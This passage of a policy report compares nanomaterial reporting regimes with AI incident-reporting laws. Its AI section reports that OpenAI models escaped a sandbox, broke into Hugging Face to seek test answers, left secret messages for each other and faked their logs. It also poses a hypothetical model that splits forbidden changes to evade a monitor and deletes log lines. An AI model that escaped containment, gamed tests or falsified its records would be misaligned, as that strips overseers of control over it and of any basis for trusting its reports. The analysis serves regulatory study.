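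But excluding silica and carbon black removes only two substances, even though they account for a lot of the weight. In France, a much smaller economy, firms declared 188 categories of substance in 2025. In 2009 EPA estimated that 91 existing chemicals were probably on sale in nanoscale form. If each had just one manufacturer, one customer who processed it and one version that met the definition, EPA should have received about 180 reports. Some of the 91 would fail the novelty test, but many of the others must have several makers and many users.

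A lack of new materials is also unlikely to explain the recent decline. In mid-2025 EPA was reviewing six new-chemical notices for nanomaterials, four for carbon nanotubes and two for graphene (sheets of carbon one or a few atoms thick), compared with 14 a year earlier. EPA has to review a new chemical before production starts, whereas under the 2017 reporting rule a company largely decides for itself whether its material is novel.

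So the definition and exemptions probably explain much of the gap, and some firms probably failed to report. Nobody can say how many, because to check, EPA would need a list of the nanomaterials on the American market, which the rule was supposed to produce.

### Registering nanoforms under REACH

Since January 2020, the EU has required companies registering a substance under REACH to provide specific data on its nanoforms, and to run tests if existing studies are insufficient.

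By February 2020 the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) had received 95 submissions, covering 36 substances. It had expected about 300 substances, based on the Belgian and French registers and a European Commission catalogue of nanomaterials in cosmetics, as Bergeson and Hutton (2020) report in *ECHA Urges Companies to Provide More Data on Nanoforms*. Half of the dossiers failed a completeness check, which tests whether the required information is present but not its quality. By November, according to the Nanotechnology Industries Association, ECHA had 157 dossiers, 140 of them complete, covering 60 substances. Most companies that tried to register had evidently learned how to fill in the dossier, but 60 substances was only a fifth of the expected number.

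Eurocolour, the European pigment industry association, argued that ECHA had expected too many registrations. It examined 151 pigments and dyes on ECHA's list and concluded that 50 did not belong there, because some were soluble and others came from national registers that included materials outside the EU definition. ECHA had already lowered its estimate from 375 substances in June 2020 to 300. If we remove all 50 pigments from the 300, companies had registered 24% of the rest. If a third of the entire list was wrong, the same share that Eurocolour rejected, the figure is 30%, so mistakes in the list cannot explain most of the shortfall.

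The one-tonne threshold might explain more of it. In the French register, 72% of the declarations for production or imports are for less than a tonne. If the same share of the 300 substances fell below the threshold, only 84 would need registration, and the 60 registered would be a respectable 71%. But that figure is too generous, because REACH adds up all the forms of a substance that a company makes, so 500 kilograms of a nanoscale powder still count if the company also makes a tonne of coarse grains. A substance also needs registration if even one company in the EU makes or imports enough to reach the threshold. The true rate must lie between a fifth and 71%, a wide range given that REACH bans the sale of unregistered materials.

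Companies that create a nanoform while using a substance also have no duty to register it, though they have other duties, which may include a risk assessment, according to *Obligations of a downstream user in the context of nanoforms*, a guide from Germany's occupational safety institute (BAuA). German officials thought that some companies were creating nanoforms unknowingly. The pigment industry replied that mixing a powder into a paint or plastic takes far less energy than breaking up its basic particles.

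### A dispute about the quality of the dossiers

In August 2025 the German Federal Environment Ministry's *REACH requirements for nanomaterials in need of revision* summarised what federal authorities had learned in five years of applying the rules. The requirements were "a good first step", but many dossiers lacked the required data. Companies often failed to describe fully what their nanoforms were and what properties they had. The authorities also struggled to decide which nanoforms were similar enough to assess as a group, and lacked international test methods properly adapted to nanomaterials.

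Eurocolour and VdMi (2025), the European and German pigment associations, had responded to the report in April, before its public release. They insisted that the dossiers were complete, with "no data gaps". They argued that most pigments now called nanomaterials had been sold for decades with much the same specifications, so old studies had tested the same particles. The associations agreed that the rules for grouping nanoforms were too complicated, but warned that abolishing groups would mean repeating animal studies on every commercial grade for very little new knowledge.

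The argument about old studies is sound where a company can show that its product has not changed. To show this, it must know the size, shape and surface of the particles in both the old sample and the present product. The German authorities found that many dossiers did not adequately describe even the present product. If they are right, neither a regulator nor the company can tell whether the old results still apply. The associations cite the dossiers' success in earlier compliance checks, but those checks took place when the companies registered the substances, often before nanoform data were compulsory.

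Germany proposed changes to REACH, including a new article on nanoforms that users create. The associations objected that this could require checks on millions of finished products, in which nobody can reliably measure the original particles. In April 2026 the Commission abandoned the general revision that could have settled the matter.

### France's annual declaration

France required reporting before the United States or the EU did, and asked for less information. Since 2013, anyone who makes, imports or distributes more than 100 grams of a nanomaterial in a year has had to declare it. The German Environment Agency says that France, Denmark, Belgium and Sweden introduced national reporting because the EU had no binding scheme.

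The French government's annual report, *Éléments issus des déclarations des substances à l'état nanoparticulaire* (2026), counts 9,799 declarations in 2025. A total of 1,092 French companies and research bodies filed 9,051 of them, and foreign suppliers filed the rest voluntarily to help their French customers. The declarations covered 339,905 tonnes of nanomaterials that France produced or imported in 2024, the highest total in five years.

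| | American rule | REACH nanoform data | French register |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | August 2017 | January 2020 | January 2013 |
| Who reports | Makers, importers, processors | Makers, importers | Makers, importers, distributors |
| Minimum quantity | None | 1 tonne a year | 100 grams a year |
| How often | Once per material | At registration, then updates | Every year |
| New tests | No | Yes, if data are missing | No |
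| Result | 90 notifications by May 2025 | 60 substances by November 2020 | 9,799 declarations in 2025 |

The French total is so large partly because most of the organisations that file are distributors, which the American rule does not cover, and each declares every substance it handles. If a manufacturer sells a powder through five distributors, the French register receives six declarations for it every year, while EPA would receive one report, once. The number of substances is a fairer comparison, and France's 188 categories in a single year are still more than twice as many as EPA could have learned about from 90 notifications.

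Repeating the request made a large difference in France. In 2013 the French register received 3,409 declarations from 670 organisations. A year later it received 10,417 from 1,490. If France had asked only once, as EPA did, it would have collected about a third as many declarations as it did in the second year. Repetition also let officials correct the form. Since 2022, French producers and importers have had to report some physical properties that they could previously mark as "information unavailable".

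France's scheme succeeded despite small penalties. French law provides for a fine of up to €3,000, plus up to €300 for each further day the firm fails to declare, while the American chemicals law allows penalties of tens of thousands of dollars a day. But firms in France are more likely to notice when another firm has not declared. Each declaration gets a number, which the supplier can pass to its customers, who enter it in their own declarations instead of describing the particles. Only 8% of declarations in 2025 did not include a supplier's number. A distributor that doesn't receive one has a reason to ask for it, so customers do some of the regulator's checking.

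The number of French organisations declaring was 27% lower in 2025 than in 2014, though it has been steady for three years. The register cannot show whether the missing firms stopped handling nanomaterials, merged, or just stopped declaring.

### What the French data are worth

Shared numbers also spread mistakes, because a manufacturer's error passes to every customer who uses its number. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that in 2020 Anses, the French health and safety agency that runs the register, reviewed the register's first five years and complained of missing and poor-quality data. The register had received more than 52,000 declarations for those years.

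Some answers are still of little use. In 2025, when firms had to report what kind of article their material would end up in, they chose "other" 86% of the time. The government's report suggests that firms may find the question difficult. A powder distributor may also not know the answer, because its customers decide what to make.

Anses' *Exploitation des données issues de la déclaration annuelle des substances* (2025) concludes that the register already largely succeeds in tracing nanomaterials through the French economy. The register describes the substances in detail but has only patchy information on their uses, the workplaces that handle them, and the exposure of workers and people living nearby. Anses wants a separate declaration for each site, an end to exemptions, and a change in the law to make risk assessment an explicit purpose of the register.

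The French register could shrink if it adopted the EU's 2022 definition of a nanomaterial, which counts only "identifiable" particles within a cluster. French ministries have asked what effect this would have. Anses' *Note d’appui scientifique et technique* (2026) warns that "identifiable" is subjective, and that firms could use it to argue that silica, whose particles are hard to tell apart once fused, no longer qualifies. The register could then lose a substance that makes up about 42% of the weight of nanomaterials France produced and imported, even if production stayed the same.

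### Canada's list

Canada avoided some of the arguments about definitions by naming substances. In 2015 it published a list of 206 and required companies to report if they had made or imported more than 100 kilograms of any of them in nanoscale form during 2014. A company still had to know its particle size, but it could easily check whether its substance was listed. However, officials can only list substances they already suspect are on the market. The survey also happened only once, so it did not cover materials that arrived later.

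Canada relies on its review of new substances to cover new nanomaterials, much as the United States does. The OECD records that Canada assessed 12 nanomaterials, or substances that might be made at the nanoscale, in about a year. Canada imposed conditions on a multi-walled carbon nanotube because of the risk from inhaling it. It also required anyone planning to make or import iron potassium oxide as a nanomaterial to supply updated studies first.

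### Did anyone use the data?

French public health bodies have requested extracts from the register more than 28 times since 2013. They have used them, for example, to study construction workers' exposure to titanium dioxide and to support epidemiological research. ECHA also based its estimate of 300 substances on the French and Belgian registers. Without them, ECHA might have thought 36 registered substances was a reasonable response. EPA had no comparable list when the reports due to it did not arrive.

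REACH has produced some of the toxicity data that the registers lack. German authorities began evaluating nanoscale zinc oxide in 2017, using studies companies had to submit. In April 2024 the German Environment Agency concluded that the nanoforms tested were about as toxic to aquatic life as other zinc compounds (Bergeson and Hutton, 2024, *UBA Concludes REACH Evaluation of Environmental Aspects of Nano Zinc Oxide*). Regulators had wanted this kind of answer from the beginning, but it took seven years and covered only the environmental effects of one substance.

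France could have asked for similar data. The law behind its register lets the government demand information on toxicity and exposure from any firm that declares a nanomaterial. After 13 rounds of declarations, the government has never used this power.

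## What must AI developers now report, and are they doing so?

Among the nanomaterial rules, France's register collected the most because firms had to file every year and their customers could notice a missing declaration. The reporting rules for frontier AI are much newer. Developers now publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, as many had already promised to do. Incident reports are harder to find. California's incident-reporting rule took effect in January 2026, and the state has not published a count of the reports it has received.

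### The duties in December 2026

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports incidents | Developers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| To whom | The Commission's AI Office | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
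| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| What stays confidential | Trade secrets and other confidential data given to officials | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Trade secrets and security details removed from published documents |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |

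The AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, hand it to the AI Office on request and publish a summary of the training data. A developer whose model poses systemic risk must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act requires developers to report these incidents "without undue delay", for which the voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days. The Code also adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list of incidents to report, with a deadline of five days.

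SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report with each new frontier model. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, review it every year and follow it. They may not make misleading statements about their compliance (Fortune, 2026). Besides reporting incidents, they must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. These summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and tells the state in writing. Companies can submit both incident reports and summaries confidentially through the state's filing page (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*).

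*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to ease what is essentially Collingridge's dilemma, by making companies produce evidence that can inform later rules. By that standard, the law succeeds if officials learn things from it that they would not otherwise have learned.

New York's law is similar but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster. Illinois's law, SB 315, defines a reportable incident in the same words as the other two.

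The American penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. California's apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that amount in about 26 minutes. Under the EU's rules, the same company could owe $600 million.

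### Federal rules

The United States had a federal reporting duty for a little under 15 months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The reports were to cover training plans, protection of model weights and safety test results. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

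The department never published a count of what it received, so nobody outside government can say what the duty achieved. EPA was slower, but its nanomaterial rule survived the change of president in January 2017, partly because an agency must follow a formal process to repeal a regulation, while a president can revoke an executive order with a signature.

No federal law has replaced the order or overridden the states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a second executive order that Trump signed on 11 December 2025. It directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", but leaves those laws in force unless a court or Congress overrides them. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states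 were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

Members of Congress have proposed national rules. The sponsors of one House draft, the Great American AI Act, presented it as a starting point, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the draft with the state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026). In September, Mission Local reported that the country still had no comprehensive AI law, and in mid-November the Governor of California was still criticising the lack of federal oversight.

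The state laws allow for the possibility that Congress will legislate. New York's new office can accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for reporting incidents, according to Davis Polk, and California's law has a similar provision.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The first serious test of the state laws came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that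 Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI had said anything. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines whether the state laws required a report of the incident. The laws define four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and none of these applied. The fourth covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, but only if the behaviour happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic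 risk.

Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in arguably met the condition about evaluations, because OpenAI was testing hacking skill and had not set out to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. KQED overstates the exclusion in reporting that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena were less sure about deception, since the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and no public information at the time showed whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. They considered catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited.

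California decided that the law did not apply to the break-in. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

A few weeks later, in late August, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study the risks of advanced AI, published an investigation. According to Mission Local, it found that OpenAI's agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. The faked logs are much better evidence of deception than anything Arnold and Llerena had in July. They don't settle whether the incident showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, so California might still have reached the same conclusion, but the state announced its view before the public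 knew about the logs.

The case illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the laws. To decide whether it must report an incident, a company has to establish whether its model was deceptive and whether the risk of catastrophe has risen. But officials need a report before they can investigate those same questions.

The EU's rules might have fitted the break-in better. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, and an attack on another company's servers looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, so OpenAI may have had to report it to the AI Office within five days of learning that its models were involved. But the AI Office could not impose fines until August, and a model that OpenAI had not released carried out part of the attack.

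### A model that evades its monitor

A quieter event would be harder for outsiders to notice. Suppose in December 2026 a developer is using a frontier model to work on the company's software. Engineers discover that the model has been splitting forbidden changes into small pieces so an automated monitor won't flag them, and that it has deleted lines from its activity log. They stop the agent and restore the log. Nobody is hurt, and nothing leaves the company's network.

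In California this comes close to the fourth kind of incident. The model deceived its developer and evaded monitoring during real work, so the exclusion for evaluations does not apply. The remaining condition is that the deception increased catastrophic risk, and the company is the first to judge whether it did. The company could argue that the risk did not increase, since its engineers caught the problem. It could equally conclude that a catastrophe would be much harder to stop if the model hides its work. Both readings are defensible, but only the second would require the company to send a report within 15 days.

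A company that decides not to file an incident report might still mention the event in its next summary of internal risks, if it has carried out a risk assessment and thinks the event is important enough to include. None of this applies to models trained with 10²⁶ operations or fewer, which apparently include most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026.

New York's law would not require a report in December because it is not yet in force. If the same thing happened in January, the company would have to make the same judgement about catastrophic risk, but would have 72 hours to report instead of 15 days.

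In the EU the event is probably not a serious incident, because it caused none of the harms on the Act's list. It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that a developer uses only internally, since it mainly regulates models that companies place on the European market. A company that has signed the Code of Practice may have to update the risk report it gives the AI Office, but only if the event undermines its argument that the model's risks are acceptable.

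The public would not learn of the event directly under any of these laws. California exempts incident reports and internal-risk summaries from its public records law, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. Officials may pass the reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but when they do, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. CalMatters (2025) notes that even lawmakers may receive redacted versions. An employee worried about the model could report it to the authorities, but that report would be exempt too. The Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report on incidents, with the information anonymised and aggregated.

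### What the laws have produced so far

That yearly report will give the public its first count. It is due on 1 January 2027, and the state has not filed one yet, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The European Commission has not published a count of serious incidents either.

California's first count may be very low. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that when legislators passed the law, no frontier company had met its thresholds for an incident report. She added that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the report shows no incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether nothing serious happened, companies interpreted the definition narrowly, or some broke the law. EPA had the same difficulty interpreting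 its 90 notifications.

Outsiders can check the published documents, so more evidence exists about them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against misaligned behaviour in models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune, the group said the model had reached that level but OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before release. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework.

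An outside group with no special access could make a specific accusation only because OpenAI had published its framework and was legally required to follow it. Under the voluntary commitments of 2023, the group could have accused OpenAI only of breaking a promise. But OpenAI also writes the framework, so it has a reason to keep the wording vague. Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed these frameworks should be.

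Enforcement has mostly followed news reports and companies' own announcements. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the Hugging Face break-in became public, and the state sued OpenAI in November. The court has not yet ruled, and no developer is publicly known to have paid a fine under SB 53 or the EU's rules on general-purpose models.

### Have legislators avoided the mistakes made with nanomaterials?

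The AI rules are clearly better than the American rule on nanomaterials in requiring companies to report repeatedly. EPA asked only once for a report on each material. AI developers have to publish a report with every new frontier model, review their frameworks each year and, in California, keep sending summaries of internal risks. In France, repeating the request roughly tripled the number of nanomaterial declarations in a year. Repeated reporting should also help with AI, because it lets officials compare what a company says about successive models.

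Another weakness of EPA's rule was that it required firms to report only data they already held. California's duty to summarise "any assessment" of internal risk comes close to repeating this. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment with no legal minimum standard, companies have a reason to do the assessment less rigorously or skip it. The state can limit the problem by penalising a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, but the developer decides what the framework commits it to. The EU goes further by requiring testing of models with systemic risk, much as REACH requires companies to fill gaps in their data on nanoforms.

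The definition of an incident is at least as unclear as EPA's "unique and novel properties". Both tests depend on facts that mainly the company knows, and a company that is unsure can save itself trouble by deciding it does not have to report. AI companies have a weaker financial excuse for not reporting. A nanomaterial firm might have had to spend tens of thousands of dollars to find out whether the rule applied, whereas Arnold and Llerena say the state laws require little more than the date of the incident and a brief summary.

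California also withholds whole incident reports from the public from the start, whereas nanomaterial firms had to claim confidentiality for particular data and EPA could publish the rest. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank with officials, and some details of an attack would help other attackers. But after the break-in at Hugging Face, outside researchers worked out many of the important questions from public information: how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the models had, and how long OpenAI took to notice. If the only account had been a confidential report to state officials, those researchers could not have helped.

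EPA had no list of the companies that should have reported, whereas California can easily name most of the AI developers but has no list of incidents. KQED asked how often models in development had gone rogue at companies that decided not to mention it, and concluded that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could answer. Some incidents become public because someone outside the company notices them. Hugging Face saw the intruder in its own systems, and Mission Local mentions a Reuters report that tied OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. But when a model deceives only its own developer, there is no outside victim to report it.

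Auditors could look for such cases, but so far they depend on the developer's permission. OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. SB 53 does not require audits. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required them every year, and state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local he believes it would have covered the break-in.

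California has since begun to build a system for auditing AI, though slowly. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed two laws in September. One sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, and the other requires the state to create a register of auditors by January 2029. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both because national and international standards for such audits were still being developed.

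### Should companies have to report more?

The Office of Emergency Services defends a narrow reporting duty. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that legislators did not mean SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity problem at an AI company. This concern is reasonable, because an office that received thousands of reports of minor misbehaviour could miss the few that mattered, and engineers dealing with an emergency should not have to spend the first day writing to regulators.

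Arnold and Llerena propose a broader duty that takes account of this. Companies would report events that were unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology or hacking, or exposed a failure of safety or security, even if nobody was harmed. Only the most severe cases would need a rapid report, and companies could include the rest in periodic filings, with some information anonymised and combined. Officials would also have the power to investigate and to change the list of reportable events as they learned which ones mattered. In the monitor example, the company would have to report the deletion of the log lines as a safety failure without first deciding whether it made a catastrophe more likely.

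OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, has also asked California to strengthen it, as Constantin reported in August (*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The recommendations Newsom released in November include wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing throughout a model's development, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Until the Legislature acts on them, a California developer that catches a model evading its monitor still makes the first decision about whether it must tell the state.

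## Could regulators restrict nanomaterials before harm was shown?

Reporting rules let firms keep selling nanomaterials while officials collected information about them. Governments could also restrict a material first and leave the firm to justify its use. They did this quite often, but nearly always for one substance or use at a time and never for nanomaterials as a whole.

### The call for a moratorium

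The ETC Group, a campaign organisation that had helped put nanotechnology's risks on officials' agenda, made the strictest demand. In 2002 it called for "an immediate moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials", as quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Call for moratorium on commercial nanomaterials*. During the moratorium, it wanted governments to set up a global process to evaluate the technology's effects on health, the environment and society. The group's *Size Matters!* (2003) extended the demand to synthetic nanomaterials that researchers were making in laboratories.

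ETC Group pointed out that firms were already putting nanoparticles in cosmetics, wound dressings and sunscreens, including some for children. There was a real gap in regulation, because regulators did not test a nanoscale ingredient if they had already approved a coarser form of it. *UK study calls for extra safety measures for nanotechnology* (Kalaugher, 2004) quotes Ann Dowling, who chaired the Royal Society's study, making the same complaint a year later. She wanted regulators to assess nanoparticles as new chemicals.

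No government declared a moratorium. Several were paying to develop nanotechnology, and by November 2003 the US Congress had passed a bill authorising nearly $3.7 billion for research (Reynolds 2003, *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*).

A ban also had no clear target. In *Transnational Models for Regulation of Nanotechnology* (2006), Marchant and Sylvester found that treaties prohibiting chemicals cover a few substances with well-demonstrated harms, such as the 12 in the original Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants. Even for such substances, agreement often depended on industry. The treaty to protect the ozone layer became feasible only when DuPont, the main maker of ozone-depleting chemicals, had found substitutes and agreed to stop production. Marchant and Sylvester could not identify any use of nanotechnology hazardous enough to single out for a ban. EU law also had no general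 definition of a nanomaterial until 2011, so a ban in 2003 might have covered the carbon black in car tyres.

Officials could also choose a milder restriction. The Royal Society's 2004 report found no justification for a moratorium on research, provided that governments regulated appropriately, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Latest UK findings call for caution, regulation, research*. But the Royal Society recommended a full safety assessment of nanoparticle ingredients before sale, even if regulators had already assessed the same substance in larger form. ETC Group asked whether this was a "de facto moratorium". The requirement would have come close to one for new ingredients, because laboratories had not yet agreed on how to test nanoparticles.

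Some opponents attacked a broader ban than ETC had proposed. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Shutdown of nanotech irresponsible and dangerous, says CRN* (2003) objected to halting all research and development, when ETC was asking only for a stop to commercial production. The objection applies better to ETC's later version, because toxicologists needed samples to find out whether nanotubes were harmful, and a ban on making them in laboratories would have delayed the evidence needed to lift it.

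### Permission to make a new chemical

The United States already had a way to restrict individual materials. A company that wants to make a chemical that is new under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) has to go through these steps:

1. The company sends EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it starts production. It describes the substance, its uses, the planned volume and the likely exposure, and attaches any test results it holds. It does not have to run new tests first.
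2. EPA reviews the notice and, since 2016, must reach a finding. If the agency has too little information for a reasoned evaluation, or concludes that the substance may present an unreasonable risk, it has to impose restrictions.
3. EPA and the company usually settle the restrictions in a consent order, which lets the company start production on stated conditions. The order binds only that company.
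4. EPA can then extend similar conditions to everyone else through a significant new use rule. Any firm that wants to use the substance in a way the rule designates as new must notify EPA at least 90 days ahead and go through another review.

Without the last step, the conditions would bind only the first company. Once it starts production, the substance joins EPA's inventory, and a competitor could make it without filing a notice or following the order.

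Suppose a company wants to sell a new carbon nanotube to battery manufacturers, and nobody has tested what happens when animals inhale it. EPA could allow the sales but require respirators for anyone handling the dry powder and forbid the company to discharge any into a river. If a rival later wanted to put the same nanotube in spray paint, the significant new use rule would require the rival to ask EPA first.

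The OECD document lists the usual conditions for the almost 300 nanomaterial notices since 2005: protective equipment for workers, no releases to surface water or directly to air, and no uses beyond those in the company's notice. EPA says it imposes them "because of limited data", not because it has found the materials harmful. EPA says it has also required some companies to run health and environmental tests, which neither its voluntary programme nor its 2017 reporting rule did.

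EPA received only about 15 notices a year, whereas firms had volunteered 123 materials in less than a year in 2008. But EPA got much more from each notice, because it could set conditions before production began. Companies also had a strong reason to file, because they could not lawfully make their product if they ignored the new-chemicals rule, whereas ignoring the voluntary programme had just saved them some paperwork. A company in a hurry to start production has to identify itself and answer EPA's questions, so EPA doesn't need a list of manufacturers to get started. It still has to catch those that never file, and some nanotube makers had not filed.

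This system has two large gaps. It covers only new molecules, so manufacturers of nanoscale titanium dioxide can avoid it. The public can't easily see what EPA has restricted, because companies' confidentiality claims sometimes prevent the agency from revealing that a significant new use rule concerns a nanomaterial.

### Nanosilver in court

Nanoscale silver also counts as an existing chemical under TSCA, but firms that sell it to kill bacteria come under a stricter law. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act prohibits the sale of any pesticide that EPA has not registered, and a product that kills microbes in socks is legally a pesticide. In 2009 EPA's scientific advisers recommended treating nanosilver differently from conventional silver, because it might release ions at a different rate and carry them to different tissues. EPA therefore treated it as a new active ingredient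 under this Act.

A company normally has to submit full safety data to register a pesticide. If it has not had time to produce the data, EPA can grant a conditional registration, which lets the company sell the product while it does the studies. EPA must first find that the product will cause no unreasonable harm in the meantime and that its use is in the public interest. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, challenged two of these registrations.

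In December 2011 EPA conditionally registered AGS-20, a powder of silver particles 1 to 10 nanometres wide, which HeiQ Materials wanted to add to clothing, blankets and carpets. EPA (2011) required HeiQ to submit further studies within four years or lose the registration. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2013), the ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, depended on one calculation about a three-year-old who wears and chews treated fabric.

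EPA started from a dose of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, which had caused no harm to mice in a 28-day study. It divided this by the child's estimated dose to get a margin of exposure. To decide how large the margin should be, it multiplied three safety factors of ten:

10 (people may be more sensitive than mice) × 10 (some people are more sensitive than others) × 10 (data on nanosilver are incomplete) = 1,000

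EPA's rule required action to reduce the risk if the margin was 1,000 or less. For fabric with a surface coating of AGS-20, EPA estimated the child's dose at 0.00050 milligrams per kilogram a day. The margin was therefore 0.5 ÷ 0.00050, or 1,000. EPA nevertheless wrote that all its margins exceeded 1,000 and that no action was necessary.

The judges noticed the error themselves. EPA replied that the unrounded dose was 0.000497, which gives a margin of 1,006, but the court held that the data were not precise enough to support the extra digit. EPA also argued that its assumptions were so cautious that a margin near 1,000 was not a concern. The court accepted this "as a practical matter" but held that an agency must follow its own rule. It overturned EPA's finding on surface-coated textiles and rejected NRDC's other objections, including that EPA should have considered infants and exposure to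 other nanosilver products. One of the three judges would have ruled for NRDC on every issue.

The third factor of ten accounts for missing data. If the data had been complete and the results in mice the same, the required margin would have been 100, and the coated fabric would have passed easily. EPA could restrict a product more tightly because nobody had studied it enough, and a company could get looser limits by doing the studies.

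In May 2015 EPA conditionally registered NSPW, a nanosilver preservative made by Nanosilva for plastics and textiles. EPA found this to be in the public interest because NSPW contained less silver than conventional preservatives and released less of it, so it had the "potential" to reduce the amount of silver reaching the environment.

In *NRDC v. USEPA* (2017), the Ninth Circuit accepted that NSPW used and released less silver than conventional-silver products. It also deferred to EPA on toxicity. The agency had calculated that nanosilver in plastics would have to be at least five times as toxic as conventional silver to raise concern. But the environmental benefit depended on manufacturers switching from conventional silver to NSPW without also adding it to products that had contained no silver before, and EPA had no evidence for either assumption.

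Suppose one maker's chairs contain 10 grams of conventional silver, another's contain none, and NSPW needs only 1 gram of silver to do the same job. If the first maker switches to NSPW, total silver falls from 10 grams to 1. If only the second maker adds NSPW, the total rises to 11. The court cancelled the whole registration. It held that EPA could grant approval before it had data on long-term risk, but first needed evidence of the public benefit.

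This was apparently the first time a court had overturned a conditional registration on these grounds, according to the law firm Wiley's *Ninth Circuit Invalidates Nanosilver Conditional Pesticide Registration* (2017). The Center for Food Safety, another of the groups that sued, celebrated the ruling in *Court Strikes Down Federal Approval of New Nanotech-Pesticide* (2017) for keeping the product off the market. The ruling kept it off for about three years. In February 2020, EPA (2020) proposed to allow NSPW in textiles only, at less than 0.003% silver by weight. In July, after reviewing additional data, EPA (2020) registered it without the earlier condition. The nanosilver now had to be embedded in plastic pellets that manufacturers melt into fibres, and tests detected no leaching from the treated textiles.

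Neither court found that nanosilver was harmful, and NRDC did not have to prove that it was. In the first case, the judges let NRDC sue because its members' children faced a "credible threat" of exposure to treated fabrics, which parents could not realistically avoid. The second case led to better data and a narrower approval. But a small company that applied in 2009 had to wait 11 years for an unconditional registration, which is a heavy burden if the product was safe all along.

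In August 2019, EPA also demanded data on 12 nanosilver products that it had already registered, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Lists FIFRA-Registered Products Covered by Generic Data Call-In for Nanosilver* (2020).

### Cosmetics and titanium dioxide in Europe

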